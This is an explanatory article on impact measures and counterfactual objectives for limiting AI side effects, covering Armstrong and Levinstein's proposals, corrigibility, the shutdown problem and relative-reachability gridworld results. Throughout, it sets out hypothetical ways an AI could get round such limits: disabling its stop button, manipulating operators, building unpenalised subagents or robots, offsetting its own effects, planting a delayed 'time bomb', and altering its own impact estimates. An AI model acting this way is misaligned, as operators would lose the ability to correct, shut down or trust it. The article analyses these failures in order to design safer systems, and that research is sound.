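# Impact measures and counterfactual objectives for limiting AI side effects, and how they fail

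## Why limit an AI's effects, and how one would measure them

Impact measures and counterfactual objectives are two kinds of proposals for restricting what a capable AI system does without first writing down everything that people value. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and an impact measure is a formula for how much an agent changes the world. Designers subtract the result from the agent's score to penalize large changes. A counterfactual objective scores the agent as if something were true, whether or not it is, such as that nobody will read its answer or that a human wanted to stop it. Researchers have tried out some impact measures in small simulated worlds, but much of the rest exists only as formulas and thought experiments.

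The usual starting example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward and the route through it is shorter than the route around it. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change that an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require.

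A penalty for breaking the vase would protect only the vase. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody may be able to think of every such disruption and assign it a penalty. The objective gives zero weight to whatever it leaves out, so the agent will sacrifice it for even a tiny gain on the task. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, similarly criticises explicit lists of constraints as laborious to write, brittle, and unlikely to carry over to new settings.

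The list of prohibited effects also grows with the agent's abilities. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of the goal "filter spam", which a weak system pursues by sorting messages but a very powerful one could satisfy by shutting down the internet. A designer who adds "and don't kill anyone" then has to add clauses about imprisonment, lost happiness, lost liberty, and so on as the system becomes able to do more.

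A penalty on impact in general looked like a way around all this. Disruptions are more alike across tasks than the tasks themselves are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both leave the furniture standing. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the present state of a room partly reflects what people prefer, and a change that ignores those preferences will more often make it worse than better. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, describe the hope that low impact may be an easier objective to give an AI than the full range of human values. They connect it to a test that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, in which an AI must place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Impact research addresses the requirement to do nothing else.

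### Reward and penalty

Most of this work uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical scores, called rewards. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state of the world. The designer chooses a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives four steps from now counts as 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards.

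In a version of the vase problem with invented numbers, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the far side of the room. The straight path takes four steps, the first of which breaks the vase, and the path around the vase takes six. Stepping straight ahead has a Q-value of 0.66 and stepping aside has a Q-value of 0.53, so an agent that maximises reward breaks the vase for a gain of about 0.13.

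Armstrong and Levinstein give the general form of the remedy:

U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task itself, such as curing cancer or filtering spam, R is the impact, and μ is the penalty weight, which sets how much impact counts against success at the task. The agent maximises U. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) applies the same template one step at a time. After each action, the agent receives its task reward minus a weight times the new state's deviation from a comparison state.

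Krakovna and colleagues pair the vase with a second task, making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette no matter how much anyone wanted it, but a penalty can allow the omelette and still protect the vase. Suppose, in the invented example, that a broken vase and a few broken eggs each count as an impact of 1, penalized at the moment of breaking, and that the omelette also earns 1 after four steps. With a penalty weight of 0.2, walking through the vase is worth 0.46 and going around it is still worth 0.53, so the robot goes around. Making the omelette is also worth 0.46, while standing idle is worth nothing, so the robot breaks the eggs. At a weight of 0.1 the robot would break the vase, and at 0.7 it would not make the omelette.

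So the formula contains no test of which effects the task required. It weighs the gain from the task against the penalty for impact, and relies on the necessary effects adding more to the gain than to the penalty. This works only if the gain has an upper limit. An agent that earns a point for every paperclip, without limit, can always make enough paperclips to outweigh the penalty for any amount of damage. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want u to be bounded, with a score near the maximum fairly easy to reach, while R has no upper limit.

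### The baseline and the deviation measure

Most of the difficulty is in defining R. Krakovna and colleagues split the definition into two choices that a designer can make separately. The baseline is the state or course of events with which the agent's effects are compared. The deviation measure is the rule that turns the difference from the baseline into a number.

A baseline might be the state of the world when the agent started, or the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The two differ when something other than the agent changes the world. If a person eats a sandwich while the robot works, the room has changed since the start, but it would have changed in the same way without the robot. An agent penalized for every difference from the starting state has a reason to take the sandwich away.

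The obvious ways to measure deviation fail. Every action affects everything that happens later, if only by changing the positions of particles, so a rule to "change nothing" would forbid every action. Measuring how much matter an action moves is no better. Naiff and Goel relate an argument in which an AI calculates that its work has very slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human being would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. The result also depends on how the environment is represented. Amodei and colleagues note that an environment with a spinning fan counts as constant under one representation and as constantly changing under another.

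Naiff and Goel add a third element, the agent's own model of the world. Lifting a finger can alter the weather months later, but people who want an AI to have little impact don't mean effects of that kind. A penalty can sensibly count only the impact that the agent can predict.

All this casts some doubt on the original hope of doing without human values. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna described the work as "minimalistic value alignment", in which the agent may not do exactly what people want but should at least avoid catastrophes. She also thought that a useful measure that ignores human values is probably impossible. One of her examples, which she credits to Armstrong, is an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill matters only if the water is special in some way, and that cannot be computed from the physical change alone. Her case for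 impact measures is therefore more modest than the one in the early papers. She argues that a separate penalty term, even one shaped by people's preferences, would make the agent's objective easier to understand.

### Observing a fact and setting it

"What would have happened if the agent had done nothing" is a counterfactual, meaning what would happen if one fact had a particular value, whether or not it actually does. Both families of proposals depend on the difference between counterfactuals and ordinary inference from evidence, which are easy to confuse.

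*ML beyond Curve Fitting*, an introduction to causal inference, uses an espresso machine to explain the difference between observing a value and setting it. A gauge shows the boiler's pressure, which lies between 0 and about 1.1 bar. Someone who sees the needle at 1 can conclude that the pressure is close to 1. Statisticians call this conditioning on an observation and write it p(pressure | reading). If someone instead pushes the needle to 1 by hand, the pressure doesn't change, and the needle no longer carries any information about it. This is an intervention, written p(pressure | do(reading)), and the distribution of pressure is the same whatever number they choose.

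Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, place these on a ladder described by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with seeing at the bottom, doing in the middle and imagining at the top. Imagining starts from what actually happened and changes one part of it. For example, the needle stands at 0 this morning because the owner forgot to switch the machine on. If the owner had remembered, the needle would have stood near 1, but if somebody had bent it to 1 instead, the boiler would still be cold.

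An impact measure's baseline depends on whether one conditions on the AI being off or intervenes to turn it off. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the future given that the AI comes on with the future given that it does not. They use conditioning for simplicity, but remark in a note that a causal supposition might suit some purposes better. Suppose the AI stays off mainly on days with a power cut. Conditioning on the AI being off would then select mainly days with dark streets, and the measure would treat a normal day's street lighting as an effect of the AI. Intervening to turn the AI off on a normal day would leave the electricity running, so the streets would be lit in the baseline too.

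A counterfactual objective uses the same operation for another purpose. The forum post *Stop button*, by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, explains how an agent could compute one. The agent needs a causal model of the world, in effect a program that simulates it, with an identifiable variable for "a human wants to press the stop button". As the simulation runs, the agent keeps resetting that variable to the stipulated value, whatever the rest of the model implies. It then scores its plan on the result. Frightening or flattering the operators doesn't improve the score by changing what they want, because no action can change that variable inside the simulation. If the objective depended on the operators' actual wishes, changing those wishes could raise the score a lot.

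### The shutdown problem and corrigibility

An agent can have a reason to disable its shutdown button even if it has no fear of death or wish to survive. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent, that being shut down before the end leaves it with 0, and that it expects a 20 per cent chance of its operators pressing the button. If it leaves the button alone, its expected value is 8. If it can disable the button in a way that reduces that value of 10 by 1, it can expect 9. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, quoted in *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024), is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

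Weak systems do not raise the difficulty. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no information that people could shut it down and no means of stopping them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists some of the ways an agent with both could avoid shutdown: it could disable the shutdown code, physically block the button, manipulate the programmers into not pressing it, or build new agents that have no button.

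Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent must not try to cause the press because a designer might make shutdown so rewarding that the agent gains by alarming its operators until they press the button. It must be competent because an agent that does nothing would meet the other conditions. Soares and colleagues chose the button as the simplest model of a wider property, and do not expect anyone to solve AI safety by installing literal buttons.

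They call that property corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down. Their definition has four parts. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the fault. And it preserves the programmers' control as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so that any agent it builds is also corrigible. An agent that always stopped on command would still fail the last part if it left a second agent running.

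Soares and colleagues doubted that penalties could produce such a disposition. If an agent gains from deceiving its programmers but incurs a penalty for "deception", it gains most by misleading them in a way that the penalty's definition does not cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil, which no sensible engineer would do. They had penalties for specific misdeeds in mind, but an impact penalty has the same weakness because the task still rewards large effects that the formula fails to count.

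An impact measure limits how much the agent changes the world, whatever its reasons. A counterfactual objective instead removes the agent's reason to influence one chosen variable, such as the operators' wish to press the button, and doesn't limit its effects on anything else. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled's follow-up post, describes the idea as rewarding the causal connection between what humans want and what happens, rather than the outcome itself.

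Because of that narrowness, an agent can obey the button and still have its original goal pursued, either through a second AI that isn't connected to the button or by shutting down and then starting again. In the discussion under *Stop button*, tailcalled conceded that the proposal does not stop the agent from building such an AI, and relied on an impact measure to prevent that.

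## Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever turns the AI on as their baseline. To give that world a nonzero probability, they send the "on" signal through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write X for the event that the signal gets through and ¬X for the event that it doesn't, and compare the future under each.

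The designers can make the signal's failure as rare as they like, because P(rain | ¬X) is the chance of rain among the worlds where the signal fails, and it doesn't depend on how many such worlds there are. Armstrong and Levinstein also put the AI in a sealed box, but they rely on the penalty to restrain it. The box keeps people from seeing whether the AI is running. If people could tell, they would behave differently, and the AI's mere existence would count as an impact.

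### Twenty billion questions

An exact state of the world, down to the last particle, either contains the running AI or doesn't, so no such state is possible under both X and ¬X. A comparison of exact states would show a total difference whatever the AI did. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore sort worlds into coarse cells. They choose a huge number of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds belong to the same cell if all these quantities match. With V_w for the list of values in world w, the penalty is

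R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

For each possible list of values, the AI estimates two probabilities, one if the AI is on and one if it is off. R is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any list.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities. Three hundred yes-or-no questions give about 10⁹⁰ cells, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of questions. They hope that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of the answers. The AI only estimates the quantities, so nobody has to measure them, and rough definitions are good enough. A stock exchange's "closing figures" could be defined as the signal on a particular wire, even though that wire would carry only noise in a world without the exchange. Designers have to leave out anything tied directly to X, such as the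 AI's own electricity use.

Armstrong described an earlier version of this measure in a 2012 forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He concedes that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping every chosen quantity at the value it would have had without the AI, so the measure has to deter the AI before it is that powerful. Naiff and Goel note, however, that the measure treats changes to the world the same whether the AI makes them itself or builds a subagent to make them.

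Taking the maximum can understate the AI's impact when there are so many cells. Suppose that without the AI the future is equally likely to fall into any of a million cells, and that with the AI it is equally likely to fall into any of a million different ones. No cell's probability has changed by more than one in a million, so R is only 0.000001. The formula therefore heavily penalises an AI that steers the world towards one particular outcome, but may barely penalise one that wrecks the world unpredictably. *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggests adding up the differences over all cells instead, which here would give 2, the highest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work.

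### Chaotic effects

Comparing probabilities limits the penalty to effects that the AI can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because he gets apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. If the AI could not foresee this, it would have given Alice about a 50 per cent chance whether it was on or off, so the breakfast would add nothing to the penalty. If it chose the apricots because it knew they would lead to Alice's victory, her chance with the AI on would be close to 100 per cent, and the penalty would be large.

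For this comparison to work, the AI has to estimate each probability separately and then subtract, as *The mathematics of reduced impact* specifies. An AI that directly estimated the difference between the two actual futures would predict that turning it on changes the path of some hurricane, and would count that as a large impact even though it couldn't predict where the hurricane would go.

In the discussion under that post, Yudkowsky predicted that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects and force the world back onto the course it would have taken without the AI. Another commenter answered with a simple model in which a hurricane depends on a million random events, as if it struck whenever an odd number of a million coins landed heads. Turning over any one coin changes whether the hurricane strikes, but the probability of a hurricane stays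 at 50 per cent as long as at least one other coin is fair and unknown to the AI, so the nanotechnology would have nothing to cancel.

This is a good answer for effects the AI can't predict, but useful work also has effects it can predict. Another commenter imagined researchers asking an AI whether a certain program ever halts. The AI works out that it does, that answering "yes" amounts to proving a theorem, and that the theorem will lead to a new energy technology. Refusing to answer might have an even larger effect, because it would reveal how much the question matters. An AI that has to keep the future close to its baseline therefore has a reason to do something drastic.

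Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Low impact* describes the same problem in an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the world's death rate where it would have been without the cure. This is called offsetting, where the agent undoes an effect of the task itself so that the world matches the baseline. Taylor et al. (2016), a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the main problem with Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal is that it fails to separate intended consequences from side effects. Its example is an AI that builds a house for its operator and then keeps the operator out, because living there would affect the operator's career and the local economy.

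Taylor et al. suggest exempting whatever follows causally from the completed task, such as somebody living in the house. But in Arbital's example of an AI that paints cars pink with self-replicating nanomachines, the owners' surprise and the machines' further spread both follow from the completed task. People would want to penalise only the spread, and it is hard to separate the two effects without asking which is bad. Taylor et al. accept that their distinction is imperfect and would also have the AI ask its operator about possible effects.

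### Three other measures

Armstrong and Levinstein's second measure treats the AI as a piece of news. If the AI has little impact, learning that it was turned on should hardly change anyone's expectations about anything they care about. They take a large set of utility functions, each of which scores possible worlds by a different standard, and a large set of facts that are compatible with both X and ¬X. The penalty is

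R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

where E is an expected value and the maximum runs over every utility function u′ and every selection S of the facts. Including S exposes effects that cancel out on average. An AI that improves harvests in wet years and ruins them in dry ones might leave the expected harvest unchanged, but the damage appears once S contains the fact that the year is dry. The set of utility functions should cover more or less everything that people might value, and Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that a superintelligent system could select it. Human values therefore return as a list of candidates, although nobody has to decide which of them is right.

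The third measure is detectability. If nobody today could tell from the evidence whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. The AI estimates what an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would conclude from all the data in the world at some later time, perhaps fifty years on. The penalty is the expected difference between the probabilities the reasoner would give to those data under X and under ¬X.

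An ideal reasoner with all the data might always find some trace of the AI, however careful the AI was. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore also consider how much of the data the reasoner would need. They give it a random sample and define ρ as the smallest fraction of the data at which the sample is expected to be ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, which is enough to turn even odds into about 91 per cent confidence. An AI that has rebuilt the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample is enough to detect it. They define the penalty R as ρ, but ρ is larger for an AI that is harder to detect, so subtracting it from the score would reward the AI for being easy to detect. The penalty would need to fall as ρ rises, as 1 − ρ does.

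The last approach compares only the shapes of the two probability distributions, by their averages, spreads and peaks, and ignores what the worlds contain. Without a powerful AI, many futures are possible, so the distribution is wide. An AI that controls events would concentrate the distribution on outcomes that suit its goal. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a controlled future might still produce a distribution with a similar shape, and that designers would have little idea what produced the match.

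The standard way to measure how much two distributions differ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is useless here. It is

D(P_¬X ‖ P_X) = Σ P_¬X(w) · log( P_¬X(w) / P_X(w) )

where the sum runs over all worlds w. In every world that is possible under ¬X, the signal failed, so that world has probability zero under X. Each such term divides by zero, and the total is infinite no matter what the AI does. A penalty that is infinite for every action gives the AI no reason to prefer a gentle one. Armstrong and Levinstein mention other divergences that stay finite, but leave open whether any of them would work.

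### Letting useful work through

All these measures could work perfectly and still produce an AI that does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein think it is unsafe to fix this by starting with a penalty weight μ so high that the AI stays idle, then lowering it step by step until the AI begins to do something useful. The operators might take a million steps without seeing any action, and the next step might take them straight past the safe range.

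An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. An AI can do nothing, which scores 0 on the task with no impact, do a modest job, which scores 0.5 with an impact of 10, or take over the factory, which scores 1 with an impact of 15. The modest job beats doing nothing only when μ, the weight on impact, is below 0.05, but the takeover already beats doing nothing below about 0.067. As the operators lower μ, the AI switches directly from doing nothing to taking over the factory, and no setting makes it choose the modest job.

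If the modest job scored 0.95, the AI would choose it for every weight between 0.01 and 0.095, which is why a score near the maximum should be easy to reach. But the operators don't know these numbers in advance. Naiff and Goel add that the operators might not notice when the weight had left the safe range, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that they don't.

Armstrong and Levinstein argue that if people can tell the AI has done anything at all, they may report and discuss it, which could affect economic policy and future AI development. There might then be no penalty weight at which the AI does something useful with little impact. They conclude that designers should specify the desired effect and exempt it from the penalty.

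The simplest exemption is for an output channel. The AI sends a message O, and if the AI is off, a random generator sends one instead, so that the same message has some chance of appearing either way. The penalty then compares P(V_w | X, O) with P(V_w | ¬X, O), which means comparing the real world with one where the generator happened to produce the same message. Whatever people do because of the message happens in both worlds and adds no penalty, while a secret escape from the box would still be penalized. The message itself is unrestricted, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn that it can still be very dangerous.

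A stricter version exempts the AI's success instead of its words. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random pick replaces its recommendation if the AI is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the operators announce that the advice was good. A random pick earns this announcement one time in a thousand. The AI can make the announcement much more likely, but the world that follows has to stay close to the one that would have followed if a random pick had earned it.

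### Two AIs and a laser

Armstrong and Levinstein's most elaborate scheme uses two AIs, each meant to have a small effect, to produce a large one. In their example, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, but a single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser because saving the planet is an enormous impact. The designers therefore build two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate, and her objective counts only worlds in which Bob is off. Bob calculates the vertical coordinate, and his objective counts only worlds in which Alice is off.

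Alice's objective counts only the worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the laser has no correct vertical coordinate and will miss, so giving the right horizontal coordinate changes almost nothing, and she gives it. Bob gives the vertical coordinate for the same reason. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid. If Alice hid something dangerous in her output, or escaped to take over the world, the impact would be large even with Bob off, so the penalty should deter her.

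Armstrong first described the scheme in a 2015 forum post, *high impact from low impact*, where commenters objected that a capable AI would realize it was being tricked. But Alice doesn't need to hold a false belief. She can be almost certain that Bob is on, because her score comes only from the worlds where he isn't. The scheme therefore combines a counterfactual objective with an impact measure. Another commenter found a more serious problem, which is that the asteroid hits Earth in the worlds where Alice is scored, so she can ignore any harm that the collision would cut short. She could finance new computing hardware with a Ponzi scheme, selling only to people who would not ask for their money back before the asteroid arrived.

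In a follow-up, *high impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong described what he called a critical flaw. Instead of giving the coordinate, Alice could build a robot that gives it if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Her objective counts only what happens if Bob is off, so nothing restrains the robot when Bob is on, which is the case that actually occurs. He proposed also requiring that a superintelligent observer studying Alice's output be unable to tell that Bob's status mattered to her, but said the idea still had problems.

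The problem gets worse if Alice and Bob are mobile robots that can see each other, because each has to act as if the other were off while watching it work. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots to invent complicated explanations for this, after which their behaviour becomes undefined. In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong tried to avoid this by defining the robots' goals only through events whose probability changes by less than a factor of 100 when the other AI is switched on. That limit allows a laser that cuts the risk of collision tenfold, but it also allows a plan that makes nuclear war fifty times more likely. When a commenter raised this, Armstrong replied that it might be the fatal flaw.

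Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), questioned whether the laser example needs an impact measure. If designers had a precise mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they could use a safe system that only solves mathematical problems. Without such a model, the AI has to work out the physics itself, and its "correct" coordinate might affect the world through a mechanism nobody intended.

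### What happens if the AI stays off

The baseline depends on what people do when the signal fails, and they would most naturally try again. If they start an identical AI a minute later, the world given ¬X soon contains an AI doing exactly what the first would have done. The first AI then has almost no impact by its own measure, however much it does. Arbital, which credits Armstrong with the observation, describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other fails. Each can calculate that it makes almost no difference, even though together they transform the world.

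Armstrong's answer, in *humans get different counterfactuals*, is to send the signal through two gates. The first blocks it 1 per cent of the time. The second, which defines X, blocks it with some minute probability, and the operators can't tell which gate blocked it. If the second gate blocks one signal in a million, operators who see a blocked signal should be about 99.99 per cent sure that the first gate was responsible. A one-in-a-hundred event doesn't make them doubt their whole understanding of the world. It is also likely enough for them to plan for, and they can commit in advance not to switch the AI back on immediately. They carry out the same plan in the rare case that defines the baseline, when the second gate blocks the signal.

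Waiting doesn't remove the problem if another AI eventually arrives, as a commenter on the forum LessWrong showed with a "time bomb" objection. Suppose that if the first AI stays off, people will turn on a similar one three months later. The first AI builds a device that will destroy the world or seize control of it in the fourth month, expecting that its replacement would have built the same device with the same date. The device would then go off in month four whether the first AI is on or off. The two futures differ only in the months before that, so the penalty is small. The replacement can reason the same way if it too would have had a successor.

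The bomb counts as low-impact only if the AI expects its replacement to build one too. If it expects a harmless replacement, the bomb changes the future completely and the penalty is large. The measure is therefore equally consistent with both AIs being harmless and both being destructive.

Using a different kind of AI as the replacement doesn't help much, as the same commenter pointed out. If the other design is safe, people could have used it instead. If it isn't, the baseline already contains a catastrophe, and the first AI gets a low penalty for causing a similar one. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AI disregard later attempts to turn it on, but don't give details. An operator could promise never to run another AI, but the promise would have to cover everyone else who might build one, for the whole period the penalty covers.

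### The AI's own estimates, and many AIs at once

In all of these measures, the AI calculates its own penalty from its own probability estimates. An AI that could modify itself might change how it makes those estimates so that its actions no longer appeared to have any effect. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the reply that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions kept the commitment, but they don't find it fully reassuring. If the program defines the estimates as the output of "that box over there", someone can alter the box. Changing how the AI processes its inputs could have the same effect without changing the formula. Naiff and Goel think an AI has a stronger incentive to do this kind of tampering than to tamper with a reward signal, because an AI that no longer registers its own impact is also free to pursue its goals in the real world.

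Even if every AI calculates its penalty honestly, each penalty covers only one AI's effects. A thousand AIs that each raise the probability of some event by a tenth of a percentage point could together make it almost certain. Alice and Bob use this deliberately when they deflect the asteroid, and other groups of AIs could do it by accident. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce. They call this a patch for one problem and warn that patching stops when people can no longer think of reasons a design is unsafe, which may be well before it is safe.

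## Penalising lost options

Armstrong and Levinstein explored impact mainly through arguments and thought experiments. Krakovna told AXRP that she wanted to see what a measure would do in a specific example, because otherwise the idea was "not really grounded". In 2018 she and her colleagues proposed relative reachability, which treats impact as a loss of options and is simple enough to run in small simulated worlds. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is whole, and the penalty depends on how many situations it has ruled out.

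### Relative reachability

The measure is built on reachability, which is how easily an agent can get from one state of the world to another:

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N]

Here x is the present state, y is the state to be reached, and N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. The discount factor γ_r makes distant states count as less reachable, and the maximum selects the best policy for getting there. If γ_r is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. In the undiscounted version γ_r is 1, so distance doesn't matter, and R is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

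Relative reachability compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

For every state y, the formula takes the reachability of y from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the agent's current state. It replaces negative results with zero, so only losses count, and then averages over all |S| states.

Suppose a robot can stand on any of five squares and a vase is either whole or broken, which makes ten states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all ten, since it can always break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, the robot can no longer reach the five states with a whole vase, so the undiscounted measure gives a deviation of 5/10 = 0.5. If a detour around the vase lowers task reward by 0.2 and keeps every state reachable, the detour is better when 0.5 times the penalty weight exceeds 0.2, so the weight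 must be above 0.4. This assumes that the penalty applies only once. With some baselines it applies again at every later step, and then a smaller weight is enough.

If the robot can glue the vase back together, the undiscounted measure doesn't penalise breaking it, but the discounted measure still does, because states with a whole vase now take longer to reach.

Earlier work on safe exploration mostly used a simpler measure, which depends only on whether the agent can get from its current state s back to the baseline state s′. Krakovna and colleagues call this unreachability and define it as 1 − R(s; s′). Any irreversible action raises it to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one of a hundred vases has no reason to spare the rest. Under relative reachability, the penalty grows with each broken vase. With two vases there are four states, and breaking one vase gives a deviation of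 1/2, while breaking both gives 3/4. But each further vase adds only half as much as the one before. The tenth adds less than 0.001, so the undiscounted measure barely distinguishes ten broken vases from a hundred.

An impact measure could instead penalise a drop in empowerment, which measures how reliably an agent can reach many different states. But an agent that destroyed a vase while gaining some unrelated option might have as much empowerment as before, so the penalty could miss the loss. Relative reachability compares the states one by one, so making one state easier to reach can't offset making another harder to reach.

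### Three baselines

The formula doesn't specify which state to use as the baseline. The simplest choice is the state of the world when the agent started, which works well when only the agent changes the world. To show what happens when other things change it too, Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, that represents a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, and taking the sushi off the belt on the way adds no steps.

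Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't reach any state that contains it. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent is penalised for this loss, so it takes the sushi off the belt, like the robot that takes away the sandwich. This is called interference: the agent stops changes that others make because they would be penalised as impact. A more capable agent could interfere on a much larger scale. In a remark added to the AXRP interview, Krakovna worries that it might take control of its environment to keep people from eliminating options.

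The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the person would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing since the start. In a gridworld, doing nothing means choosing a "noop" action every turn, so the agent stays where it is.

But the inaction baseline creates another problem, which appears in a second conveyor-belt world. Here a vase is moving towards the end of the belt, where it will fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline but is whole after the rescue, and a discounted measure penalises this difference. If breaking the vase would take three steps, a state with a broken vase has a reachability of 0.73 instead of 1. The agent receives a small penalty for this at every remaining step of the 20-step episode. Since it has already collected its reward, it avoids further penalties by putting the vase back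 on the belt and letting it break.

This is offsetting, as when the AI cures cancer and then restores the old death rate. Whether the agent does this depends on how the penalty counts differences. In the undiscounted version, a state with a broken vase is fully reachable as long as the agent can still break the vase, so the rescue incurs no penalty to offset. If the measure counts gains in reachability as well as losses, the agent again has an incentive to break the vase after rescuing it, because the rescue has made otherwise unreachable states with a whole vase reachable.

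The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, it is off the belt in the comparison world too, so the agent is penalised once for each change and has no reason to undo it.

A plain stepwise comparison misses delayed effects, however. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, when the comparison is made. By the time it breaks, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing on that turn, so the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by simulating inaction forward from both states. In one simulation the agent has just put the vase on the belt and then does nothing, and in the other it never put the vase there. The value of each state y is its average reachability along the simulated future, with later steps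 weighted less:

RV_y(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_k γ^k R(s_k; y)

where s_k is the state after k steps of doing nothing. Suppose the vase breaks two steps later, the break rules out half of all states, and γ is 0.9. The agent then pays 0.9² × 0.5, or about 0.41, at the moment when it puts the vase on the belt.

### Results in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and deviation measure in both conveyor-belt worlds and in a third world where the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it can no longer be moved. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still move it afterwards. The agent can't restore the exact starting state in either case, because it ends up on the other side of the box.

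They trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes, averaged the results over 20 runs, and scaled them so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world, 0.98 in the vase world and 0 in the box world, so only the box world needed a penalty. The other two mainly test for bad behaviour that a penalty can introduce.

| Deviation measure | Baseline | Sushi (interference) | Vase on belt (offsetting) | Box (size of damage) |
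|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Unreachability | Inaction | Pass | Pass only if undiscounted | Fail |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Pass | Pass only if undiscounted and counting losses alone | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |

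Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline failed in the sushi world, scoring 0, and the discounted version with the inaction baseline failed in the vase world with the same score. Attainable utility, a related measure that compares how well the agent could pursue various goals, gave nearly the same pattern of results as relative reachability.

Unreachability with the starting-state baseline should cause interference, but it passes in the sushi world because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always 1 and doesn't affect the agent's choices. Krakovna described this on the AXRP podcast as an artefact of the gridworld.

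The way Krakovna and colleagues set the penalty weight also limits what the results show. They tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance function, hidden from the agent, that represented the designer's true preferences. So the experiments show that a good weight existed in each of these worlds. A designer who could compute such a function would have little need for an impact penalty. The agent also had a perfect simulator for predicting what would happen if it did nothing.

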